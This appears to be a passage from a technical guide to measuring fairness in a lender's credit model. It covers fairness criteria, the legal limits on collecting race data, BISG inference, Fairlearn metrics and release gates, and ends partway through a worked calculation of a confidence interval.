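Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue for using one threshold for everyone, which holds all applicants to the same standard. If a repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default costs it $400, lending is profitable whenever the chance of repayment is above 80%, whichever group the applicant belongs to. They prove that a single threshold like this is the best rule when nothing else constrains the decision, but that requiring equal selection rates or equal false positive rates generally makes the best rule a different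 threshold for each group. To meet such a requirement, the lender might have to refuse someone with an 82% chance of repaying and approve someone in the other group with a 78% chance.

This argument depends on the quality of the score. A score that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated, but a single threshold of 50% then excludes all of group B. Sharad Goel, a co-author of the paper, accepts the point in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, where he warns that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". He still thinks parity of error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

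The case for **equal error rates** starts with the people harmed by the errors. A defendant who would not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a high score, and in Broward County such a defendant was about twice as likely to get one if Black as if white. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra time for people who would not reoffend differs between groups by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. If a high rating added one year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not.

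One weakness of error rates is that they also depend on who applies. If 120 more people from group B applied with no chance of repaying, and the lender refused them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though no earlier applicant would be better off.

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that, of eleven statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness. He imagines giving people coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and predicting heads for anyone whose label is above 50%. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone. Suppose the people are split between two rooms, one with ten coins labelled 90% and ten labelled 10%, the other with ten labelled 60% and ten labelled 40%. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal, yet the expected false positive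 rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. In Hedden's own version, the predictions violate every criterion except calibration. He accepts that a violation may be evidence of unfairness, but denies that it is unfair in itself. His claim covers only the predictions, which people may still use unfairly.

*People are not coins* (2022) replies that the coin example leaves out what makes most predictions about people contentious. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit score describes how other people with similar records behaved. The paper accepts that the rejected criteria aren't necessary for every fair system, but argues that they may be necessary for the common kind, including credit scoring, that predicts one person's behavior from other people's.

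Others doubt that calibration should have special status among fairness criteria. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that a lack of calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary hiring we don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. Everyone also belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for a group but not for its subgroups. Suppose 100 people in group B have a score of 70% and 70 of them repay. If half are self-employed and only 25 of those repay, the same score means a 50% chance of repayment for the self-employed and a 90% chance for the rest.

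**Equal selection rates** have fewer defenders as a general rule, because even a perfectly accurate model would violate them whenever base rates differed between groups. They make more sense when the lender has reason to distrust the base rates or the benefit should reach each group in proportion. Chouldechova considers them suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

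None of these arguments establishes one criterion for all purposes, and it is more useful to ask what a decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. Our lender has reasons to care about several of these criteria, so its certificate should name the one the lender chose and give the figures for the others.

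### The trade-off with accuracy

The criteria would conflict with each other even if nobody cared about accuracy. How much accuracy or profit a lender loses by imposing one of them is a separate question.

Some loss is unavoidable if a lender already has the best possible estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, uses the most profitable threshold, and must change some decisions to meet a fairness criterion. For example, equalising selection rates by approving more of group B would mostly add bad loans. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) extends the analysis to other measures of performance and gives a way to check whether a separate threshold for each group is still the best solution.

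The size of the loss depends on what the lender counts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) distinguishes a loss that counts both kinds of error from one that leaves out refused applicants. The second suits lending because the lender never sees refused applicants' outcomes. By that measure, the 68 good applicants our lender turned away add nothing to the loss, so a rule can be optimal for the lender and still harm applicants.

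Equalising error rates may also reduce accuracy for only one group. When Smola and Smola equalised both error rates on three datasets, the group that was harder to predict did no worse than under its own best threshold. The rates became equal because decisions about the easier group got worse. Another way to narrow the gap is to find better features for the harder group, which could also raise accuracy.

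The trade-off can vanish when many models are equally accurate. Our lender's model makes 172 mistakes on 1,200 applicants. Another model might make six fewer bad loans in group B and six more in group A, and so be just as accurate. The gap in precision would shrink from 12 points to about 6, though a gap of 6.5 points would open between the false positive rates. A lender that has trained only one model can't tell whether such an alternative exists. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others, who found models with more equal false negative rates in four public-policy problems without losing precision. They thought this was possible because each program had a limited number of places. The result isn't guaranteed, and the search at Upstart found only a somewhat less accurate alternative.

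**Biased labels** can even reverse the measured trade-off, making a gain in accuracy look like a loss. Suppose again that 20 of the 96 people in group B whom the lender counts as rightly refused would in fact have repaid. The model's accuracy for the group is 84% according to the lender's records, but its true accuracy is 74%. If the model also approved those 20 people, its recorded accuracy would fall to 74% while its true accuracy would rise to 84%.

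Equalising base rates in the data doesn't necessarily remove disparities between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and others that resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10 percentage points remained when measured against data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the protected trait.

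## Finding out who belongs to which group

The calculations so far assume that the lender knows which applicants belong to group B, but often it doesn't. *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) reviewed interviews with practitioners and found that auditors often have no record of people's gender or race. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) gives three usual reasons: the organisation never collected the data, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. The gaps may also be larger for some groups than others, for instance if people who expect discrimination are more likely to skip the question.

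### Asking applicants

Asking people is the most direct method, and researchers judge the other methods against self-reported race. For most consumer loans in the United States, however, the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions.

Mortgages are the largest exception. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask anyone borrowing to buy or refinance their main home for their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants can refuse, but if they do so in person or on a video call, the lender must record their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname. If they leave the question blank on a mailed form, the lender doesn't have to ask again. Mortgage data is therefore a mixture of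 people's own answers, staff guesses and blanks.

Small-business loans will be another exception. According to the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*, a rule revised in May 2026 requires lenders, from January 1, 2028, to record the race, ethnicity and sex of the business's principal owners.

A lender can also ask applicants which group they belong to as part of a "self-test". The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines this as a study that is designed specifically to check compliance with the credit discrimination law and produces information the lender couldn't get from its own files. A survey of mortgage applicants can qualify. If the lender corrects any likely violation, regulators and applicants generally can't use the results to prove a case under that law. A statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't get this protection, so a lender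 that calculates approval rates by group from its own records may be creating evidence against itself, unless another privilege applies, such as attorney-client privilege.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can test for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

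One exception covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers (the companies that develop AI systems) of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers (the organisations that use a system) and to AI systems that are not high-risk.

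Article 4a allows a company to process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The company must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access to it, and keep it from other parties. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects loan applicants, but a lender then can't repeat the check on the same people.

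The permission already applies, but the duty to look for bias comes later. The high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from those rules unless someone substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 4a does not require testing of any other system.

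The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, the National Law Review reports. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Other people's records

A lender that can't ask applicants about a trait such as race may be able to link its files to records that already contain it. North Carolina's voter file includes self-reported race. But the match covers only registered voters, who may differ from loan applicants, and it can link an applicant to someone else with the same name. Many places have no such file. California doesn't collect race when people register to vote, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) explains in a study of Los Angeles.

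A third party can hold the group data so that the people making loans never see it. The lender sends each decision under a code number, and the third party matches the codes to groups and returns only totals. Small totals can still reveal a person's group. If a branch refused three applicants last week and the report shows that all three belonged to group B, the branch now knows each person's group. The third party can withhold small totals, but then nobody can check the smallest groups. In the United States, a lender can share self-test results with an outside auditor without losing the legal protection. In the EU, this arrangement would be hard to use for data collected under Article 4a, because other parties are not allowed to access it.

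### Inferring race from surname and address

The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial group from their surname and where they live. It starts with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood, then uses Bayes' rule to update those proportions according to how common the surname is in each group. Both sets of figures come from the US census.

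Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 residents, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. An applicant who lives there has a 20% chance of belonging to B before we look at the surname. Suppose 1 in 400 people in group A has that surname, and 1 in 50 people in group B. We would expect 2 residents from A and 4 from B to have it, so the applicant's chance of belonging to B is 4 in 6, or 67%. With s for the surname and g for the neighbourhood, the formula is

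P(B | s, g) = P(B | g) × P(s | B) / [P(A | g) × P(s | A) + P(B | g) × P(s | B)]

which gives 0.2 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.02) = 0.67.

Real estimates cover more groups. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz in one California ZIP code has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. BIFSG, a later version of the method, also uses first names.

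The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, so members of a group are equally likely to have a given surname wherever they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this is often implausible, since relatives who share a surname may live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adjusts the estimates using voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place.

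The census tables are also a weakness because they often undercount minority groups and omit many of their surnames as too rare, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Someone with an unlisted surname gets an estimate based on neighbourhood alone. Most other settings have no table of surnames by race, so *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version of the method that needs only lists of names associated with each group.

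Xin and colleagues describe a series of US enforcement actions over car loans, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, in which regulators used borrowers' inferred race as evidence of disparities. Critics questioned whether these inferences were reliable enough for cases with such large consequences. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are now considering similar methods.

### How errors change the gap

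An inference method can be right about most people and still give a misleading gap. Suppose it puts 10% of each group in the wrong one. That moves 100 people from A into the inferred group B, and 20 people from B into the inferred group A. The effect on approval rates depends on who those 120 people are:

| Approvals among misclassified people | Inferred group A | Inferred group B | Impact ratio |
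|---|---|---|---|
| No misclassification | 62% | 48% | 0.77 |
| Same rates as the rest of their true group | 62% | 53% | 0.86 |
| 30 of the 100 from A, 16 of the 20 from B | 66% | 39% | 0.60 |
| 90 of the 100 from A, 4 of the 20 from B | 58% | 65% | 0.89, with A now the lower group |

The errors in the second row are random, and the gap shrinks. The inferred group B contains 180 people from B and 100 from A, so its approval rate is a weighted average of 48% and 62%. The lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule, even though 90% of the group labels are correct. Xin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for regression, which analysts typically use to compare groups while holding other factors constant.

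The gap grows in the third row because the errors are correlated with income. The misclassified members of A live in poor neighbourhoods where most people belong to B, and the lender approves few of them. The gap reverses in the fourth row, which could happen if high earners from A had moved into B's neighbourhoods.

Studies that compared inferred with recorded race have found that inferred race can either overstate or understate disparities. Xin and colleagues found both errors, relative to self-reported race, when they linked North Carolina's voter file to car insurance prices by ZIP code. They cite two mortgage studies in which inferred race overstated disparities and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them.

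Instead of assigning each person to one group, analysts can use the probabilities as weights, so that our applicant counts as two-thirds of a person in B and one-third in A. Weighting can still hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose three applicants share that surname and neighbourhood, and the lender refuses the two from B and approves the one from A. The weighted approval rate is one in three for both groups.

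*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a correction called BIRDiE. It assumes that someone's surname doesn't help predict the outcome once their race, neighbourhood and other recorded characteristics are known. In a test on North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. A lender can't confirm the assumption from data that lacks race, and it would fail if, for example, loan officers reacted to the surname itself.

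### Bounds for missing membership

Instead of guessing, the lender can calculate every result that its records allow. Suppose another 100 people applied without giving their group, and the lender approved 50 of them. If n of the 100 belong to B, and x of those n were approved, the approval rates are

group B: (96 + x) / (200 + n)

group A: (670 − x) / (1,100 − n).

The impact ratio is lowest if the 50 refused applicants all belong to B and the 50 approved applicants all belong to A. The rates are then 96 / 250 = 38.4% and 670 / 1,050 = 63.8%, and the ratio is 0.60. It is highest in the reverse case, with rates of 146 / 250 = 58.4% and 620 / 1,050 = 59.0% and a ratio of 0.99. The lender would report 0.77 if it left these people out. Although they are fewer than 8% of its applicants, the true ratio could be anything from a severe disparity to near equality, depending on which groups they belong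 to.

Leaving out the 100 applicants who skipped the question is harmless if the lender approved them at the same rates as the other members of their groups. But the lender approved only half of them. If the approval rates were 48% for B and 62% for the other group, about 86 of the 100 would have to belong to B. That is hard to believe when B makes up a sixth of the other applicants, unless its members were far more likely to skip the question.

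Outside information can narrow the range. If the lender had good evidence that at most 30 of the 100 belonged to B, the ratio would lie between 0.67 and 0.92. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) takes a similar approach to incomplete data from separate sources. Its bounds consistently contained the true value, but the paper tested only one type of fairness measure and a limited number of variables.

Missing labels may matter less when a team is choosing between remedies. Tomar hid some or all of the group labels from the remedies in four prediction tasks based on US census data, but kept them for measuring the results. The recommended remedy changed in 37% of comparisons. It changed in 54% when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also altered the sample of records. These findings don't apply to a lender that lacks the labels when it measures the results.

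### Testing without group data

A lender can run some tests without knowing any real applicant's group. For example, it can run an audit study on itself, using pairs of fictitious applicants who differ only in race. The lender knows each fictitious applicant's group because it chose them. The CFPB accepts such tests as self-tests.

Paired testing is good at finding disparate treatment, such as a loan officer who discourages one tester and helps the other. It is much less useful for a model that never receives the trait, because such a model will pass the test just as it passes when an engineer changes the group column. Giving the testers different postcodes would show whether the model's output depends on a possible proxy, but not how many real applicants this affects.

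### The problem of categories

Even complete data depends on the categories the form offers. US mortgage applicants choose between "Hispanic or Latino" and "not Hispanic or Latino", then choose one or more of five races. BISG typically treats Hispanic as an alternative to the racial groups, so it has no category that exactly matches an applicant who ticks both Hispanic and Black.

How a lender counts people who belong to several groups can change the result. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in our group B also belong to group A, and the lender approved 30 of those 40. If it counts them only in B, the impact ratio is 0.77. If it counts them only in A, group B's approval rate falls to 41% and the ratio to 0.66. If it makes them a separate group, their 75% approval rate is the highest, and B's ratio is 0.55.

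Broad categories can also hide differences within them. Mortgage lenders can choose to offer more detailed racial and ethnic subcategories, but the CFPB dropped them from its small-business rule in 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that this excludes some of the people the law is supposed to protect. In the census figures they give for the city, people of two or more races make up about 3% of the population, but the men and women in that group each make up less than 2%. An auditor whose data had the same proportions could include them in a comparison by race but drop them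 from one by race and sex.

The mortgage form has no category for disability, and surnames and addresses don't help to infer it. Adding a yes-or-no question would only partly solve this, because it would group a blind applicant who can't complete the selfie check with a deaf applicant who has no trouble with it.

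## Computing the metrics in software

An engineer can work out our lender's selection rates by hand, but a real lender may have dozens of groups, several metrics and a new model every month. Fairness toolkits automate the arithmetic. They also reduce each comparison to a single number, but in different ways, so two tools can report different results for the same decisions.

### A call to Fairlearn

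Fairlearn's measuring tool, MetricFrame, takes three lists with one entry per person: the true outcome, the model's prediction and the person's group. For our lender, each list has 1,200 entries. In the code below, `repaid` has a 1 for everyone who would repay, and `approved` has a 1 for everyone the model approves. The precision function comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning.

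```python
from fairlearn.metrics import (MetricFrame, selection_rate,
                               true_positive_rate, false_positive_rate)
from sklearn.metrics import precision_score

mf = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"selection_rate": selection_rate,
             "tpr": true_positive_rate,
             "fpr": false_positive_rate,
             "precision": precision_score},
    y_true=repaid, y_pred=approved, sensitive_features=group)

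mf.overall, mf.by_group, mf.difference(), mf.ratio()
```

Fairlearn applies each metric to everyone, then splits the lists by group and applies it to each part. The `difference()` function subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, and `ratio()` divides the lowest by the highest. Collected in one table, the results are:

```
            selection_rate    tpr    fpr   precision
overall              0.597  0.900  0.200       0.855
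A                    0.620  0.900  0.200       0.871
B                    0.480  0.900  0.200       0.750
difference           0.140  0.000  0.000       0.121
ratio                0.774  1.000  1.000       0.861
```

The difference and the ratio in the last two rows depend only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. If the lender had a third group with a selection rate of 55%, neither would change, so engineers should also report the rates for every group.

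MetricFrame requires a list of true outcomes even for selection rates, which don't depend on them. A lender that doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid might enter zeros for them, as if they would all have defaulted. The selection rates would still be correct, but MetricFrame would report a true positive rate of 100% for both groups without warning.

An engineer can pass MetricFrame several traits, such as race and sex, and get a row for every combination. MetricFrame also accepts control features, which divide people into categories so that groups are compared separately within each one. For the Berkeley admissions data, using department as a control feature would compare men and women within each department instead of across the whole university.

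### Inputs, outputs and maintenance

Six widely known tools differ in what they need and how actively their owners maintain them. The release dates come from a list Fairlearn compiled in June 2026.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Lists of outcomes, predictions and groups | Metrics for each group, with differences and ratios | Version 0.14.0, June 2026 |
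| AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM | One dataset with true outcomes, another with predictions, and the names of the privileged and unprivileged groups | About 70 metrics, most of them comparing those two groups | Version 0.6.1, April 2024 |
| Aequitas, from the University of Chicago | A table of predictions, outcomes and traits | A report and charts comparing each group with a reference group | Version 1.1.0, February 2026 |
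| TensorFlow Model Analysis with Fairness Indicators, from Google | A model's predictions and test data | Metrics for each slice, meaning any chosen subset of the records | Version 0.52.0, June 2026 |
| SageMaker Clarify, from Amazon | Data, predictions, and the names of a favoured and a disfavoured group | Differences and ratios, both for the original labels and for the predictions | Closed to new customers on June 30, 2026 |
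| Responsible AI Toolbox, from Microsoft | Outcomes, predictions and groups | An interactive dashboard, built on Fairlearn, for comparing groups and models | No date in Fairlearn's list |

Fairlearn and AIF360 measure fairness and include remedies, while Aequitas and Fairness Indicators concentrate on measurement. Fairness Indicators suits teams that build their pipelines with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and want to keep monitoring a model after release.

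Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* has a page for version 0.15.0, but that version may not be out yet. The project published its *v0.14.0* page while that version was still in development.

Software that computes fairness metrics needs maintenance, even though formulas such as the one for selection rate don't change. A toolkit with no release since 2024 may fail to install alongside newer versions of Python or scikit-learn. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, checked 62 open-source fairness projects for recent activity and found that only 20 were actively maintained.

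Commercial backing doesn't guarantee continued development either. Amazon Web Services (AWS) will keep Clarify secure and available for existing customers but plans no new features, according to AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)*. A lender that relies on Clarify should therefore save its raw counts so that it can recalculate old results with another tool.

### Why two tools report different numbers

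Depending on the convention, the lender's approval counts (620 of 1,000 in group A and 96 of 200 in group B) can produce any of these results:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher approval rate minus lower (Fairlearn) | 0.14 |
| B's approval rate minus A's (AIF360, with B as the unprivileged group) | −0.14 |
| Lower approval rate divided by higher (Fairlearn) | 0.77 |
| A's approval rate divided by B's (AIF360 or Clarify, if the user swaps the groups) | 1.29 |
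| B's approval rate divided by the rate for all applicants (an option in Fairlearn) | 0.80 |
| Lower refusal rate divided by higher | 0.73 |
| B's share of refusals minus its share of approvals (Clarify) | 0.08 |

A difference and a ratio can point to opposite conclusions when both rates are small. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a crime-prediction model with false positive rates of 2% and 1%. The difference is one percentage point, which looks harmless, but members of one group are twice as likely to get a false alarm. The two measures are linked by the formula

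1 − ratio = difference / higher rate.

For the lender's approvals this gives 0.14 / 0.62 = 0.23, which is 1 − 0.77. Because no rate exceeds 1, requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 also keeps the difference within 20 percentage points, but limiting the difference does not guarantee a minimum ratio.

Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They asked five teams of researchers why their papers had used the difference, and all five had simply followed earlier work. But the ratio depends on whether the engineer counts approvals or refusals. In the EEOC's example of the employer who rejects people with arrest records, the ratio is 0.94 when counting the people who pass and 0.40 when counting the people who fail, while the difference is six percentage points either way.

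The choice of reference group can also change the result. Fairlearn finds the highest and lowest rates automatically, so its ratio never exceeds 1. AIF360 requires the user to name the privileged group. A user who names the wrong one will get 1.29 and may miss the disparity if the test flags only values below 0.8. The sign of a difference also depends on the tool. In AWS's Clarify, *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* is the favoured group's rate minus the disfavoured group's, whereas AIF360 subtracts in the opposite order. A script that blocks any difference above 0.10 would therefore stop the lender's model with Clarify but let it through with AIF360.

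Comparing each group with the overall rate makes the gap look smaller, because the overall rate includes the group itself. The lender passes the four-fifths rule by this measure, with a ratio of 0.804. The EEOC doesn't make this comparison, so an engineer applying its rule should keep Fairlearn's default.

AWS also suggests comparing the gap in predictions with the gap in the original labels. For our lender, the gap falls from 0.20 in the labels to 0.14 in the model's predictions, which is reassuring only if the labels are sound.

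A criterion with two parts, such as equalised odds, raises the question of how to combine them. Fairlearn reports the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates by default, with their average as an option. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* averages the sizes of the gaps. AIF360's "average odds difference" keeps their signs, so they can cancel out. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents a library from the investment company, uses the name "average odds" for a formula that reverses the sign of one gap. The table below keeps group A's true and false positive rates at 90% and 20% and varies group B's:

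| B's true and false positive rates | Larger gap (Fairlearn) | Average size (IBM) | Signed average (AIF360) | Signed average (Fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 15% | 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 80% and 30% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

In the second row, the model is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B, and AIF360's average is zero. In the third row, the model is stricter with everyone in group B, and Fidelity's average is zero. The GitHub change request *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio* proposed an average for Fairlearn. The contributor didn't consider it more revealing than the larger gap, but wanted to add it because people discuss it, possibly as a result of its inclusion in AIF360.

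Empty groups are another source of disagreement. If the data contains nobody with a particular combination of race and sex, Fairlearn enters "NaN", for "not a number", in that row. The library that handles its tables skips such entries by default when finding the highest and lowest values, so the group drops out of the comparison. If a group has members but no approvals, however, its precision is undefined, and scikit-learn's function returns 0 by default, with a warning. The ratio for precision then falls to 0.

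Finally, an engineer can compare either decisions or the scores behind them. If the lender's scores are calibrated, they average 60% in group A and 40% in group B, a ratio of 0.67, while the ratio for approvals is 0.77. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives a stricter definition of demographic parity for scores, which requires the same share of each group to score above every possible threshold. It also lists other names for demographic parity, including "statistical parity" and "disparate impact", so a metric's name isn't enough to identify the calculation.

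### Turning a check into a release gate

A release gate is an automatic test that a model must pass before the pipeline puts it into use. The lender could add one after the call to MetricFrame:

```python
counts = group.value_counts()
passed = (set(counts.index) == {"A", "B"}
          and counts.min() >= 100
          and mf.ratio()["selection_rate"] >= 0.80)
```

The first two conditions guard against missing data. If a faulty file contained only group A, the highest and lowest rates would be the same and the ratio would be a perfect 1. The way the engineer writes the last condition also matters, because in Python a `<` or `>=` comparison with NaN is always false. A gate that blocks ratios below 0.80 would therefore let an undefined ratio through, while a gate that requires at least 0.80 would stop it.

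The team should choose the metric and its conventions before it sees the results, and it needs a reason for the limit. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, the documentation of another toolkit, gives an "acceptable range" of 0.8 to 1.2 for the impact ratio. That range isn't symmetrical. If the lender approved 50% of group B, the ratio would be 0.81 and pass, but with the groups swapped it would be 1.24 and fail. The same page defines the success rate with the formula for precision, and an engineer who copied it would get 0.86 for our lender instead of 0.77. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial that uses Fairlearn, warns that meeting a limit doesn't directly imply legal compliance.

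The lender must also decide which slices to test. A gate on the overall ratio could pass a model that treats group B badly at one branch or for one type of loan. Testing every slice would catch this but would also block some good models, because ratios in small groups vary by chance. One compromise is to block a release when a large slice fails and to send failures in small slices to a person for review.

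A team sometimes has a good reason to release a model that fails, for instance if the model it replaces has a larger gap. Someone outside the team that built the model should decide whether to grant a waiver, give the reason in writing and set an expiry date. Otherwise, people under pressure to meet a deadline can excuse their own model.

The log should let someone else repeat the check, so it should include the versions of the data and the model, the threshold, the exact formula, the counts for each group, the result and any waiver. It should also record the toolkit's version, since updates can change results. For example, Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* fixed an error in how MetricFrame estimates uncertainty when group membership is missing for some people. The log should include failed attempts too, because a team that tries ten models on the same test data and records only the one that passed makes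 the gate look stricter than it was.

Even with a well-designed gate, a small change in the counts can change the verdict. If the lender approved three more people in group B, the ratio would be 0.798 and the gate would block the model. With four more, the ratio would be 0.806 and the model would pass, although those four people are only 0.3% of the applicants. The lender could also reach 0.80 by refusing 20 more people in group A, which would not help anyone in group B. Whoever reviews a release should therefore look at the counts and a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) as well as the verdict.

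### How developers use the tools

Most public code that uses fairness toolkits is for learning about them. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for projects that used any of 13 fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidates, 204 remained after they removed projects that only mentioned a library or loaded it without using it. About 71% of these were tutorials or explorations, and 60 addressed a real problem, such as credit approval or hospital stays.

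Of those 60 projects, 50 used basic building blocks such as the number of false positives, and only about one in six directly used a metric that compares groups. None measured fairness for individuals or for subgroups that combine several traits. The study provides little evidence about banks or insurers, whose code is usually private. It also left out real-world projects with a single contributor, which lowers the share of practical uses.

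Developers can use a fairness library incorrectly. Das and colleagues describe a project on police use of force whose code subtracts 0.5 from AIF360's impact ratio. Equal treatment gives a ratio of 1, so if the developer meant to measure distance from equality, the code would give a perfect score of zero when one group is selected half as often as another.

The researchers also sorted 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' pages by topic. A third were about datasets, and a fifth asked for opinions, such as which fairness problems to look for and which metric to use. A toolkit can't answer these questions by calculation. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that practitioners often struggle to turn a real-world concern into something they can measure.

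Installation and documentation are obstacles too. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, cite evaluations that found broken dependencies, thin documentation and an assumption that users are machine-learning experts. They built a chat assistant that reads a description of a system and suggests what to test. For a sign-language translator, it flagged the lack of older signers in the test plan. They compared its features with those of 42 other tools and tried it on two systems, but they didn't measure whether it helps testers find more problems.

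For a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners*, Pandey (2022) interviewed 29 practitioners and asked them to think aloud while planning a model from medical data. Ten had used Fairlearn, nine had used AIF360 and ten had used neither. Six of the ten Fairlearn users said they would use its metrics, and between them they chose five of the 17 available. Four of the nine AIF360 users said they would use its metrics. All four chose the difference in selection rates, and together they chose four of the 71 metrics available.

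Pandey also cites a comparison of eight toolkits in which Fairlearn was the only one that didn't suggest the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline. A developer who accepts a toolkit's suggestions may therefore apply the rule to a hospital or a bank without having decided to.

Pandey's supervisors co-wrote a larger analysis, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023). It covers 30 practitioners and a similar set of tasks, and its participants probably overlap with Pandey's, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. Participants new to fairness rarely thought about it before a tutorial on one of the toolkits, but afterwards they discussed unequal outcomes and compared metrics.

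But many participants used the toolkit uncritically, calculating every available metric without asking whether it suited the task, or accepting a model once certain numbers looked good. Balayn and colleagues saw this in six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. Whether participants used Fairlearn or AIF360 made no notable difference to how they thought about harm.

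How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more, although interviews can't establish that it was the cause. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. The ten who had worked with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines all judged the metrics according to the case they were working on.

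## How much a measured gap can be trusted

The lender's model approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B, but another 1,200 applicants from the same population would have produced slightly different rates. This variation, called sampling error, is largest for small groups, which are often the ones a fairness check is meant to protect.

### Could the gap be chance?

The usual test for a difference between two rates is the two-proportion z-test. The engineer assumes that the model approves both groups at the same rate in the wider population, then calculates how unusual the observed gap would be. The best estimate of that common rate is the pooled rate, p, which is 716 / 1,200 = 59.7%. With s for a group's selection rate and n for its size,

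z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)] = 0.14 / 0.038 = 3.7.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone would produce such a gap only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a z of 3.7 about once in 4,000 samples, so the lender can rule it out as a plausible explanation.

Whether the impact ratio is below 0.8 is a separate question, which calls for a confidence interval. The measured ratio is 0.774. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is

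√[(1 − s_A)/620 + (1 − s_B)/96] = √(0.38/620 + 0.52/96) = 0.078,

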